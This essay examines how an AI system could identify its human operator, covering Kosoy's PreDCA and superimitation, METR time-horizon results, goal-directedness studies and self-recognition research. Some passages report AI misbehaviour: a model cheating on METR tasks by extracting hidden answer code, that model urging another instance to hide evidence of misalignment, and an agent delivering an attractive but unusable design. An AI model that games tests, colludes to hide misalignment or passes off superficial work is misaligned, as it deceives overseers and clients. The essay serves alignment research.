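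METR's main measure, the time horizon, measures depth. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

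METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models do worse when a task calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

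The time a task takes people is an uneven scale for competence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. A detector that rated agents by the length of the jobs they finish would rank them inaccurately outside software.

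### When a score depends on the goal

One of METR's tests shows how much an agent's measured competence can depend on the goal an observer assigns to it. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon |
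| --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards those attempts) | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do. But the first and last rows roughly correspond to two goals a detector might consider, "solve the task within the rules" and "get the task marked as solved". The model is much better at the second, so a detector that chose the best-scoring goal would probably choose that one, and it might be right to do so.

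### How hard language models try

A model can fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately. Their score is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the agent's abilities allow − random result)

An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

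Their test used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10%, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers tested the model's measuring separately to work out how tall its towers should have been. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17.4 cm, and its actual towers average 16.8 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random towers divided by the gain its skill would allow, which is 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

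Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to bring out its full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that effort is a fairly general trait of a model.

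These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use more of their ability. The measure is attractive for a detector because it removes the advantage of raw ability, so a chess engine and a beginner who does their best could both score 1. However, the detector would need to know what the operator could achieve with full effort, and nobody can split a working life into subtasks and test each one. An operator who wants to leave at six would also score lower than an assistant that never stops.

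### Competence without a lasting goal

Everitt and colleagues measured only how much effort a model puts towards the goal in its prompt. They point out that training may also give a model competing goals, such as finishing quickly. A language model is far more capable than a game-playing engine, since it can write a poem in one conversation and stack blocks in the next. But each of these goals lasts for only one conversation, while the engine plays to win in every game.

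A detector could assign an instruction-following model a new goal for each conversation, or one standing goal, "do what the current instructions ask". The standing goal takes more bits to describe than a goal like "build a tall tower", but it would usually be the better description because the detector encodes it only once and it accounts for thousands of conversations.

Language models don't always follow their instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on reaching a goal square in simulated mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

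The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

The model may have a weak goal of collecting keys, or it may have assumed that a key in a puzzle must be there for a reason. Its route through the maze fits both explanations. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. They concluded that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish how an agent represents and pursues its goals.

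Models can also follow instructions too faithfully. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-operating agents on tasks whose goals were unsafe, unreliable or contradictory. One task was to reserve 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, which was impossible on that computer. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3%.

This result may have the same cause as the finding that models don't try hard enough, though the two seem to conflict. In both experiments, the models tended to follow instructions literally and neglect what a sensible person would have taken for granted, such as checking a measurement or stopping when the job made no sense.

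### One agent or thousands?

The assistant's supplier may be running thousands of copies of the same model at once, one for each customer. All the copies have the same policy and behave differently only because they receive different inputs. Kosoy's detector would find a single program, while a detector that drew its boundary around each conversation would find thousands of agents.

Counting the copies as one agent or many has a large effect on g. If each copy scores 40 bits in a day, 1,000 copies score 40,000 bits as a single agent, and the detector subtracts the complexity of their goal only once. If they are separate agents, none has a remarkable score, but they outnumber the operator by 1,000 to one. A system that picked at random among equally good candidates would almost certainly pick a copy. ADAM gives no bonus for extra copies, because one program describes them all.

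The copies would naturally count as one agent if they worked towards a single outcome. But suppose the operator and the colleague each ask their assistant to book the only meeting room for two o'clock. The two copies now compete, so no single goal about who gets the room explains what both do. Their behaviour fits the goal "get what my own customer asked for", but "my own customer" refers to a different person in each conversation. I would count them here as two agents of the same type, like two employees with the same training who work for rival firms.

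The answer could change if copies began to help each other at their customers' expense. METR mentions incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicted with what its developers wanted). This is some evidence that copies can cooperate on aims no customer gave them. It doesn't show that they form one agent, since separate people also ask each other to hide things.

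### Teams of AI agents

AI agents also work in teams, and a detector might count the team as an additional agent. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can lead hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents on engineering work that lasts days.

The Center for AI Safety paired two AI agents, a worker and a critic, in its 2026 tests for the Remote Labor Index because an agent working alone tended to overrate its own work. The critic opened the files and compared them with the client's instructions, and the worker made changes until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The researchers report that this improved results, but they don't say by how much. The same tests also gave models better software and up to 24 hours for each project, so the rise in scores since 2025 doesn't measure the effect of teamwork alone.

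A critic can only help with faults it notices. The researchers also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and adjusted it until it agreed with them overall about earlier models. Among newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge had trouble operating professional software, as did the agents it judged. A team of similar models may therefore miss the same mistakes, as the voters in the Kasparov game did when they passed over a better move.

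Under ADAM, a team of copies of one model gains much less from its size than a company with many kinds of specialists does. The team's program is the model's program plus a description of who does what, so the team's maximum score is only a little higher than the model's. Under g, the team can still score much higher than the model because it makes many more decisions.

A team of AI agents that completes an operator's project is less worrying to the operator than a company, because the team's goal came from the operator's request. The danger is that the lead agent misunderstands the request and a thousand subagents then act on that misunderstanding.

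### An assistant that serves its operator well

Selecting a very good assistant instead of the operator may be the hardest of these mistakes to recognise. Suppose the operator makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in a month that affect whether a report gets finished on time, and 85 of them help. The assistant makes 100 similar decisions for the operator, and 95 of them help. As before, the random policy flips a coin for each decision. If the goal takes 30 bits to describe, the operator's net score is 12 bits and the assistant's is 44. The detector would select the assistant but infer the operator's goal.

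For the report, this would be harmless and might even help. The assistant doesn't get tired or put things off, so its behaviour shows what the operator wants from the report more clearly than the operator's own behaviour. *PreDCA*'s rule that competence should fall within the human range might not exclude the assistant, because many people could also get 95 decisions right.

An AI assistant's behaviour reveals only the wishes that its operator has passed on to it. If the operator has never mentioned a daughter's school play, nothing in the assistant's work will show that the play matters to the operator. A system that adopted the assistant's goal could therefore schedule a business trip for that evening.

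The assistant may also aim for work that looks good to the operator. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model of the room was malformed. The goals "give the client a usable design" and "give the client a picture they like" lead to the same behaviour whenever the picture comes from a sound model, but to different behaviour when the model is difficult to make and the client is unlikely to open the file. If the new system adopted the second goal and pursued it more capably, its pictures would be more convincing.

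Some of the assistant's behaviour comes from its supplier. Anthropic's safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it isn't what the operator wants. If the operator were a biologist, a detector based only on the assistant's behaviour might wrongly indicate that the operator didn't care about biology.

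"Serve the operator" and "serve whoever is logged in" fit the assistant's behaviour equally well as long as only the operator uses the laptop. If the colleague borrows it while the operator is on holiday, both the assistant and the new system will start working for the colleague.

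## The system itself

The new system will eventually appear in its own world model, because the camera shows replies that the system wrote, the operator acts on them, and a model that left out their source would predict events in the room badly. An agent detector searching the model would then find the system alongside the company and the assistant, and might rank it first. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has an infinite score under ADAM, so a system close to that ideal would outrank any operator.

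A system that takes its goal from the agent it selects usually gets a goal even if it selects the wrong agent. If it selects the chess engine, it gets the goal of winning, which is evident from the engine's moves and was the engine's goal before anyone searched for an operator. But the system has no goal of its own before it selects an agent, so selecting itself gives it no particular goal. Its instruction becomes "pursue whatever you pursue", which every goal satisfies.

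### A goal that confirms itself

Suppose the office has a noisy electric heater, and the system decides each minute whether to run it. The system considers only two goals, a warm office and a quiet one, which take the same number of bits to describe. It infers its goal from its own behaviour using g, Kosoy's early measure, and then acts on that goal. At the start it has no behaviour to infer from, so it chooses at random.

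| | If it runs the heater for ten minutes | If it leaves the heater off for ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g for "warm office" | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| g for "quiet office" | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Inferred goal | Warm, by 1,024 to 1 | Quiet, by 1,024 to 1 |

A random policy would run the heater ten times out of ten with probability 1 in 1,024, which gives the 10 bits. The zeros arise because every policy is at least as quiet as one that never turns the heater off. Whichever way the coin lands, the system soon assigns its goal a probability close to 1, and each further minute adds another bit. The operator's preferences aren't part of the calculation, so voicing them wouldn't change the result.

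If the goals differ in length, the system doesn't need the coin. Before it has done anything, g is zero for every goal, so the goal with the shortest description is the most probable. A goal 8 bits shorter than another starts 256 times as probable, and the system's behaviour then confirms it. A system in this loop would therefore tend towards a very simple goal, such as making a counter go up. The penalty for complicated goals makes this worse. It rules out "act exactly as this system acts", but not "keep the office warm", which is a short goal that the system does achieve.

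*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a milder version of the problem. An agent that learns its values while it acts must start with some values, or it would have no motivation to learn. Those initial values affect what it does, so they can bias the process that is supposed to replace them, and most values give an agent a reason to preserve them. Armstrong's agent therefore has a motive to distort the evidence about its values. The system with the heater needs no such motive, because its own behaviour is the only evidence it uses.

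In pure logic, a belief about oneself can become true in a similar way. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It then takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.

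By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, then you can prove the statement. The agent can therefore find this proof if it searches long enough, and thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. Making the agent act at random now and then is a partial remedy, because it sometimes takes the $10 and sees what it gets. Random trials would not help with the heater, because they would show the system what the heater does to the room, which it already knows, but not whether it should want the room warm.

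### Why AIXI cannot find itself

AIXI could not fall into this loop, because it has no model of itself. It considers every environment that a computer could run, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Its actions enter each hypothesis as inputs from outside. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic".

This protects AIXI from the loop but makes it reckless. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Because AIXI plans its decisions and never predicts them, in the robot's place it would keep going back into the same irradiated room, each time planning to behave properly.

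A practical approximation of AIXI might not even have this protection, because it would be an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, and its world model might include that computer. The detector could then report the computer as a highly competent agent, and the system would have no way to identify that agent as itself.

### Putting the agent inside the world

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory. One consequence is that no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent nothing and rewards all the others. They then let the environment run the agent's program as well. The value of an agent becomes:

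V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of memory at time t, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into πₜ. The utility function is u, and γₜ is the weight on time t. The formula no longer has separate terms for actions and observations. A designer chooses only the initial program, π₁, up to some maximum length, and the best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

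Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its goal is to keep a certain pattern, its "heart", intact. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them. The measure accounts for damage and limited computing power, which AIXI leaves out.

However, the agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or vanish. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows us to discuss, but leave it open. Building a detector would require answering it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the most extreme version of the framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

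### Agents that predict themselves

A later paper, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023), defines an agent called Self-AIXI that also models its own behaviour. Self-AIXI is uncertain about which policy it is running as well as about its environment. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted that action. It then chooses the action that would be best if it behaved afterwards as its self-model predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the self-model predicted, and the agent updates its self-model on the improvement before choosing again. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

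Wyeth objects that one of these assumptions is close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example in which that assumption fails. An agent on an island would like to reach a better one. It swims well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives only a 40% chance that it will choose to swim, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so the agent stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

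*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the proof by having Self-AIXI sometimes act at random, but the resulting agent is only approximately optimal.

Another gap in the proof is that Catt and colleagues gave no example in which Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers. The proof needs this because a Bayesian learner can rely on finding the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses, a condition called a "grain of truth". The condition is hard to meet when, for example, two agents predict each other. If the first adds the second's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second must then add that new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on.

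*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) closes the gap with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same device.

Self-AIXI can predict what it will do, but it keeps its self-model separate from its model of the environment, so it doesn't treat itself as one of the things in the office. Wyeth and Hutter show that the obvious next step, using a single model for both actions and observations, can go wrong even in an environment that simply repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns the pattern. They don't know whether an agent of this kind would ever produce such a sequence.

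*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can use a single model for both itself and its environment. The agent forms beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. The paper proves that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use that same predictor. Two such agents can therefore predict each other without an endless regress, and copies of one agent can cooperate in games where AIXI would not.

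These agents treat their own actions as evidence about others. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the agents expect some similarity from the start. This could bring back a weak form of the loop even if the system never selects itself. Suppose the system gives a 50% chance that the operator makes the same choices as it does, and otherwise considers the operator equally likely to want the heater on or off. If the system runs the heater, it will think there is a 75% chance that the operator wants it on, and if it leaves the heater off, a 75% chance that the operator wants it off. Either choice will then seem right to the system, although the operator's reactions could still correct the belief.

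A detector can only find agents that the world model contains, so the self-selection problem becomes more pressing as AIs get better at modeling themselves. Kosoy's proposal needs a separate rule to keep the AI off the list of candidates, because the AI also looks for its own program in the world. The rule excludes agents whose existence depends on the AI's policy.

### Later versions and successors

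Telling the system to ignore the program it is running would exclude the present system but not its later versions. In one of Orseau and Ring's models, an agent outputs its next version at every step, and the new version may differ only because it has stored the latest observation. A test for identical code would no longer match the system after one step.

A looser test, such as "ignore all programs", would exclude the operator as well, since Kosoy's framework treats the operator as a program too.

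New versions can come from the system itself as well as from the supplier. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that can act on its surroundings in versatile enough ways can in principle change its own source code. It could also build a separate successor. According to *Embedded Agency*, the first agent then has all the power because it decides what to build, yet the successor also has all the power because it is much more intelligent.

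A successor that searched for its operator would find its predecessor, which is nearby, highly competent and responsible for the successor's existence. If the predecessor served the operator well, adopting the predecessor's goal would do little harm at first. But if each version learns only from the one before and correctly learns 95% of the operator's wishes that remain, only about 60% of the original wishes would remain after ten generations.

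The system and its successor can also form a loop. The present system might predict that it will build a more capable version and adopt that version's goal, while the later version adopts the goal of the system that built it. "Keep the office warm" and "keep the office quiet" are both consistent goals for the pair, so the loop alone doesn't determine which one they adopt.

### The operator and the system together

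The problem arises in its most ordinary form as soon as the system starts to help the operator. From then on, the system is partly responsible for the operator's successes and for some of the operator's apparent preferences.

Suppose the operator receives 100 invitations a month to afternoon meetings with clients. Before the system arrives, the operator accepts 70. The system wrongly predicts that the operator would rather keep afternoons free, and fills in "decline" on every invitation. The operator is busy and changes only 20 of them to "accept". As before, the random policy flips a coin for each invitation.

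| | Accepted | Declined | g for "meet clients" | g for "keep afternoons free" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month before switch-on | 70 | 30 | 15 bits | 0 bits |
| Month after switch-on | 20 | 80 | 0 bits | 31 bits |

If the two goals take equally many bits to describe, the first month favours "meet clients" by about 25,000 to 1, and the second month favours "keep afternoons free" by more than a billion to 1. Combining the two months doesn't recover the right answer, because the operator has declined 110 of 200 invitations in total. After another month like the second, the combined record gives the wrong goal about 19 bits.

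Unlike in the heater case, some information is still available. All 20 of the operator's changes were from "decline" to "accept", so a detector that knew what the system had filled in could work out that its guess was wrong. That gets harder when the influence is less visible. If the system summarises each invitation and makes the meetings sound dull, the operator may decline them without changing any default.

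Help from AI also distorts the operator's competence score, and enough of it might push the score above the range expected of humans. A detector that used that range to exclude machines could then reject the operator and choose a colleague who works without AI.

It is unclear whether the detector should remove all of this help. An operator may reasonably compare a good drafting tool to glasses, since someone who reads better with glasses is still the one reading. Unlike glasses, however, a drafting tool relies on a guess about what its user wants to write.

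*PreDCA* avoids this circularity by defining the user as they were just before the AI existed. Even then, AI may have influenced the record of the operator's behaviour, because the assistant on the laptop was already drafting replies.

### Whether language models recognise themselves

If the system could recognise its own work, it could exclude that work when inferring the operator's goals. Researchers have mostly tested a narrower ability, whether a language model can tell its own text from someone else's.

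In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to recognise their own text without special training and could become very good at it with training. GPT-4 could reliably distinguish its text from a human's. Models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a study by Davidson and colleagues, who used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested instead chose whichever answer they judged best.

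*Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models 1,000 text samples, 100 from each model, and asked them two questions about a sample: whether they had written it, and which of the ten models had. According to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), the models struggled to beat chance and tended to attribute samples to well-known model families, regardless of which model had written them.

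St. Amand and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by testing up to 21 models on the same material in several formats. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. They also tended to claim as their own whichever text they considered better. They were nearly perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

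Quality doesn't fully explain the results, though. When the researchers estimated how models would do against rivals of equal quality, 21 of 23 configurations came out above chance in the easiest format, 17 of them clearly.

A system that attributed the better text to itself would make a damaging mistake in the office. It would take credit for the operator's best paragraphs and attribute its own worst ones to the operator, making the operator look less competent than they are.

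A model's internal signals may be more reliable than its answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next word as they read text by all five. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own text than any other model's. In a wider comparison, the effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

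*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can also distinguish outputs they intended from ones they didn't, by checking whether the text fits their earlier internal activity. This could help a system notice words that someone else had inserted into its reply. It would help less with recognising a successor, because the system never had the successor's intentions.

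Such signals can also be changed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in a small Llama model that affects whether it treats a text as its own. By adjusting the pattern, they could make the model identify text it was reading as its own or as someone else's. An attacker who could do this to the new system might get it to identify its own messages as someone else's, and the detector could then attribute them to the operator.

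Even a system that usually recognizes its own messages would put many of them in the operator's record. Suppose the system wrote 900 of the last 1,000 messages and the operator wrote 100, and the system identifies the author correctly 90% of the time for each. It will attribute 180 messages to the operator, half of which it wrote itself.

More training might improve the accuracy but could bring back the bias that Panickssery and colleagues noticed. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, the rate at which the models preferred that text in direct comparisons rose by a median of 25 percentage points.

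These experiments also leave open what a model should count as itself. St. Amand and colleagues didn't test whether models distinguish text by the same running copy from text by the same model family, or by AI in general. Recognising text is also easier than the detector's task of recognising an agent in a world model, since that agent may never have written anything the system has seen.

A log would work better than recognition for messages that the system sends directly. But if the operator pastes half of the system's draft into an email and rewrites the rest, the log can show only which words the system supplied, not whether the operator kept them because they were exactly right or because the workday was almost over.

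## Picking out the operator by causal position

The new system affects some agents in the office much sooner than others. The operator reads its messages and answers within seconds. The colleague next door may hear about a message over lunch, and the message won't move any share price for months. Computational superimitation uses these causal connections to identify the operator, so it can pick the operator over another candidate with a much higher competence score.

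### Precursors

Kosoy presented the first version in 2022 as PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. To test whether the operator is a precursor, the AI changes the operator's policy within a hypothesis about the world, for example to never touching the power switch. If the AI's program doesn't run in the altered world, the operator is a precursor.

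Many other agents pass this test. The colleague could have cut the power cable, an office cat could have chewed through it, and aliens could have invaded the Earth before anyone invented computers. PreDCA therefore has to choose among precursors. For each hypothesis, the AI takes these steps:

1. Find the precursors.
2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
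3. Decide which of the precursors are human.
4. Combine the utility functions of those humans.

The AI then combines the results from the hypotheses it has kept. Alternatively, it could choose a policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by prior probability.

Discarding hypotheses defends against simulators. Someone who simulates the office could have chosen not to, which makes them a precursor of the simulated AI, and they are probably not human.

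Taken literally, though, the rule could also discard the real world. The company could have refused to pay for the system, a falling stock market could have bankrupted its supplier, and if evolution had gone differently, nobody would have existed to build it. (The evolution case is unclear, because nobody agrees what a different policy for evolution would be.) The company, the stock market and evolution are not humans, animals or AIs. If the detector scores any of them as an agent and a precursor, the rule will discard every hypothesis in which the office has an ordinary history.

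Kosoy's fuller description avoids this by classifying precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans are benign, and non-human agents in the AI's ordinary past are irrelevant. Only malign precursors cause the AI to discard a hypothesis, and most simulations should contain at least one. The company and evolution would be harmless if the classifier labelled them irrelevant. But Kosoy had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier and listed this among the proposal's main weaknesses.

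An agent whose existence depends on the AI's own policy can't be a precursor. For example, if the AI could build a successor next year, it couldn't conclude that the successor's program runs, because it leaves its own choices open when it works out which programs are running. This prevents the AI from creating an agent that is easy to please and then treating that agent as its operator. The AI can't choose itself either, because the definition covers only other agents.

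### When the AI's creation is certain

The precursor test has a problem if a hypothesis implies that the operator will certainly switch the system on. The test requires the AI to imagine that the operator does not, which contradicts the hypothesis, so the AI gets a contradiction instead of a world without the AI.

Kosoy explains that the usual infra-Bayesian counterfactual makes sense only for events that a hypothesis leaves open without assigning them probabilities (Knightian uncertainty). An AI can safely treat its own future actions this way, but not all of its operator's past actions.

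A different problem arises if the hypothesis leaves it completely open whether the AI is created. Infra-Bayesian agents judge a policy by the worst case that a hypothesis allows. If the operator might never have switched the AI on, the worst case may be a world without the AI, and the AI's policy has no effect on that world. The hypothesis then gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another.

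Kosoy suggests fixing this with a "soft" counterfactual, which also uses vaguer versions of the hypothesis, as long as they aren't much harder to describe. For example, "the operator presses the switch at nine" might become "the system runs if the operator presses the switch". The AI can then work out what happens if nobody presses it. Kosoy hopes that suitable vague versions will exist for realistic hypotheses, but hasn't shown that they do.

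The difficulty may also disappear if the operator predicted how the system would behave and switched it on only because the predicted behavior was good. The system's existence then depends on its own policy. Infra-Bayesian theory can handle that kind of dependence, so the original test works.

### Two causal cones

Even a perfect classifier would leave PreDCA with too many people to serve. Almost anyone in history could have prevented the system from existing, for instance by killing one of its designers' ancestors. Kosoy noted that these precursors might even include some earlier hominids, and proposed choosing only the nearest one.

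"Nearest" here means causally nearest. In physics, an event's future light cone contains everything it could affect, and its past light cone contains everything that could have affected it. Kosoy's method builds similar cones for the AI. The future cone starts when the AI is switched on and contains whatever its actions can affect. The past cone ends at some later time t and contains whatever can affect the AI's observations by then.

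An agent in both cones can receive an effect from the system and send one back by time t. Suppose the system displays a question when it starts, and the operator nods one second later. The operator is in both cones once t reaches one second. The colleague may need half an hour to hear about the question and come over to answer it. The operator is roughly the precursor with the smallest t.

The system also needs a measure of how strongly one agent affects another. Kosoy uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For the system's action A and another agent's observation O, it is:

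I(A; O) = Σ P(a, o) × log₂[P(a, o) / (P(a) × P(o))], summed over every action a and observation o

Suppose the system chooses one of two symbols by flipping a coin. If the operator always reads the symbol correctly, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the operator misreads one symbol in ten, it falls to about 0.53 bits. For a stock market that never receives the symbol, it is zero.

The choice of symbol has to be random. If the system always displayed the same symbol, the mutual information between the symbol and the operator's observation would be zero, even if the operator read it perfectly. If the system chose symbols based on the morning's news, they might correlate with stock market movements, because traders read the same news. Choosing at random removes that correlation. The system only has to calculate what would happen after a random choice, without actually displaying random symbols.

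The connection is weaker in the other direction, because a camera can't record every nerve signal in the operator's brain, while the operator can see every symbol on the screen. Kosoy therefore also suggests setting t to a deadline that only the operator should meet, and selecting the agent with the highest mutual information by that time.

All this requires a definition of when one program causally affects another. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one computation affects another if the first one's result controls whether the second runs or what input it receives. Kosoy had earlier suggested finding such effects by applying the bridge transform twice. The first application finds which programs are running, and the second finds which programs' outputs affect which ones run. Kosoy described two ways to connect the two applications and wasn't sure which was correct.

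### The 2023 specification

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation and simplified it. The AI starts in a room with its operator, who can see everything it displays, and a camera shows the AI much of what the operator does. This creates a short, tight causal loop between the two early in the AI's history, and the AI should have no such loop with any other agent.

Kosoy sets a threshold for the loop and treats any agent within it as a candidate, instead of simply picking the agent with the shortest loop. For each hypothesis, the AI then does the following:

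1. Identify all the agents.
2. Identify the operator among them.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no operator or more than one.
4. Infer the operator's utility function.

Finally, the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. Each hypothesis contributes the utility of its own operator, weighted by its prior probability.

Kosoy suggests that the AI could also infer each possible operator's beliefs, as well as their goals, and then look for the policy they would agree on through Nash bargaining. This policy maximises the product of everyone's gains relative to the policy the AI would otherwise have chosen. Two people with different beliefs can both expect to gain from a deal, just as two people with different forecasts may both want to bet, so the possible operators could cooperate even though they belong to different hypotheses.

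These steps define what the AI should optimise, but they aren't an algorithm that anyone could run. Kosoy hopes that a practical method can approximate them without checking every hypothesis.

### Using only the operator's past

The AI infers its goal only from the operator as they were before the AI began to influence them. Suppose the operator wants quiet while builders are drilling next door. It might be easier to persuade the operator to enjoy the drilling than to stop the builders. If the AI served whatever the operator wanted at the moment, persuasion would count as success. But its goal comes from the earlier operator, who wanted quiet, so it gains nothing by changing the operator's mind.

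Under this rule, the AI infers the goal from the operator's whole program, so it isn't limited to choices the operator has already made. But many programs could fit the operator's past, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests choosing among them by description length.

A later change of values is harder to handle. If the operator becomes a parent next year, the new wish to spend evenings at home will affect the system's goal only as far as the earlier operator would have wanted. Soto worried more broadly that the proposal would build quirks of present-day people into the future. Kosoy doesn't think this lock-in is a meaningful concern, since people's present wishes can include leaving later generations free to decide. I think this is a reasonable answer if the system infers that wish correctly, but a wrong inference would be hard to undo. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident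 of its operator's goals, it will defer to the operator only as far as those goals require.

### The office worked through

The figures in the table are invented. An agent needs a net score of at least 60 bits to count, and its loop with the system must take no more than five seconds.

| Agent | Net score | Precursor? | Shortest loop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 100 bits | Yes | 1 second | Selected |
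| Fly on the screen | 5 bits | No | 0.1 seconds | Score too low |
| Laptop assistant | 400 bits | Yes | 40 seconds | Loop too long |
| Company | 50,000 bits | Yes | 1 day | Loop too long |
| Stock market | 250 bits | Yes | 3 months | Loop too long |
| Human evolution | 1,000 bits | Unclear | 25 years | Loop too long |
| The new system | 10,000 bits | No | 0.1 seconds | Not a precursor |

The assistant is a precursor because it could have deleted the email that confirmed the system's delivery. Its loop takes 40 seconds because the system can reach it only when the operator copies text between them. The system's own loop is very short, since its camera can see the screen.

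The test picks out the operator here even though the company's score is 500 times as high, because the company takes a day to respond. The loop also excludes the market and evolution, so no one has to decide whether they are really agents.

However, the result depends on the five-second limit. If the operator takes eight seconds to read the first message, the system finds no operator and discards the hypothesis. If the limit is a minute, the operator and the assistant both qualify, and the system also discards the hypothesis. Any limit between one and 40 seconds would work in this office, but the designers have to choose the limit before they know how the office will behave.

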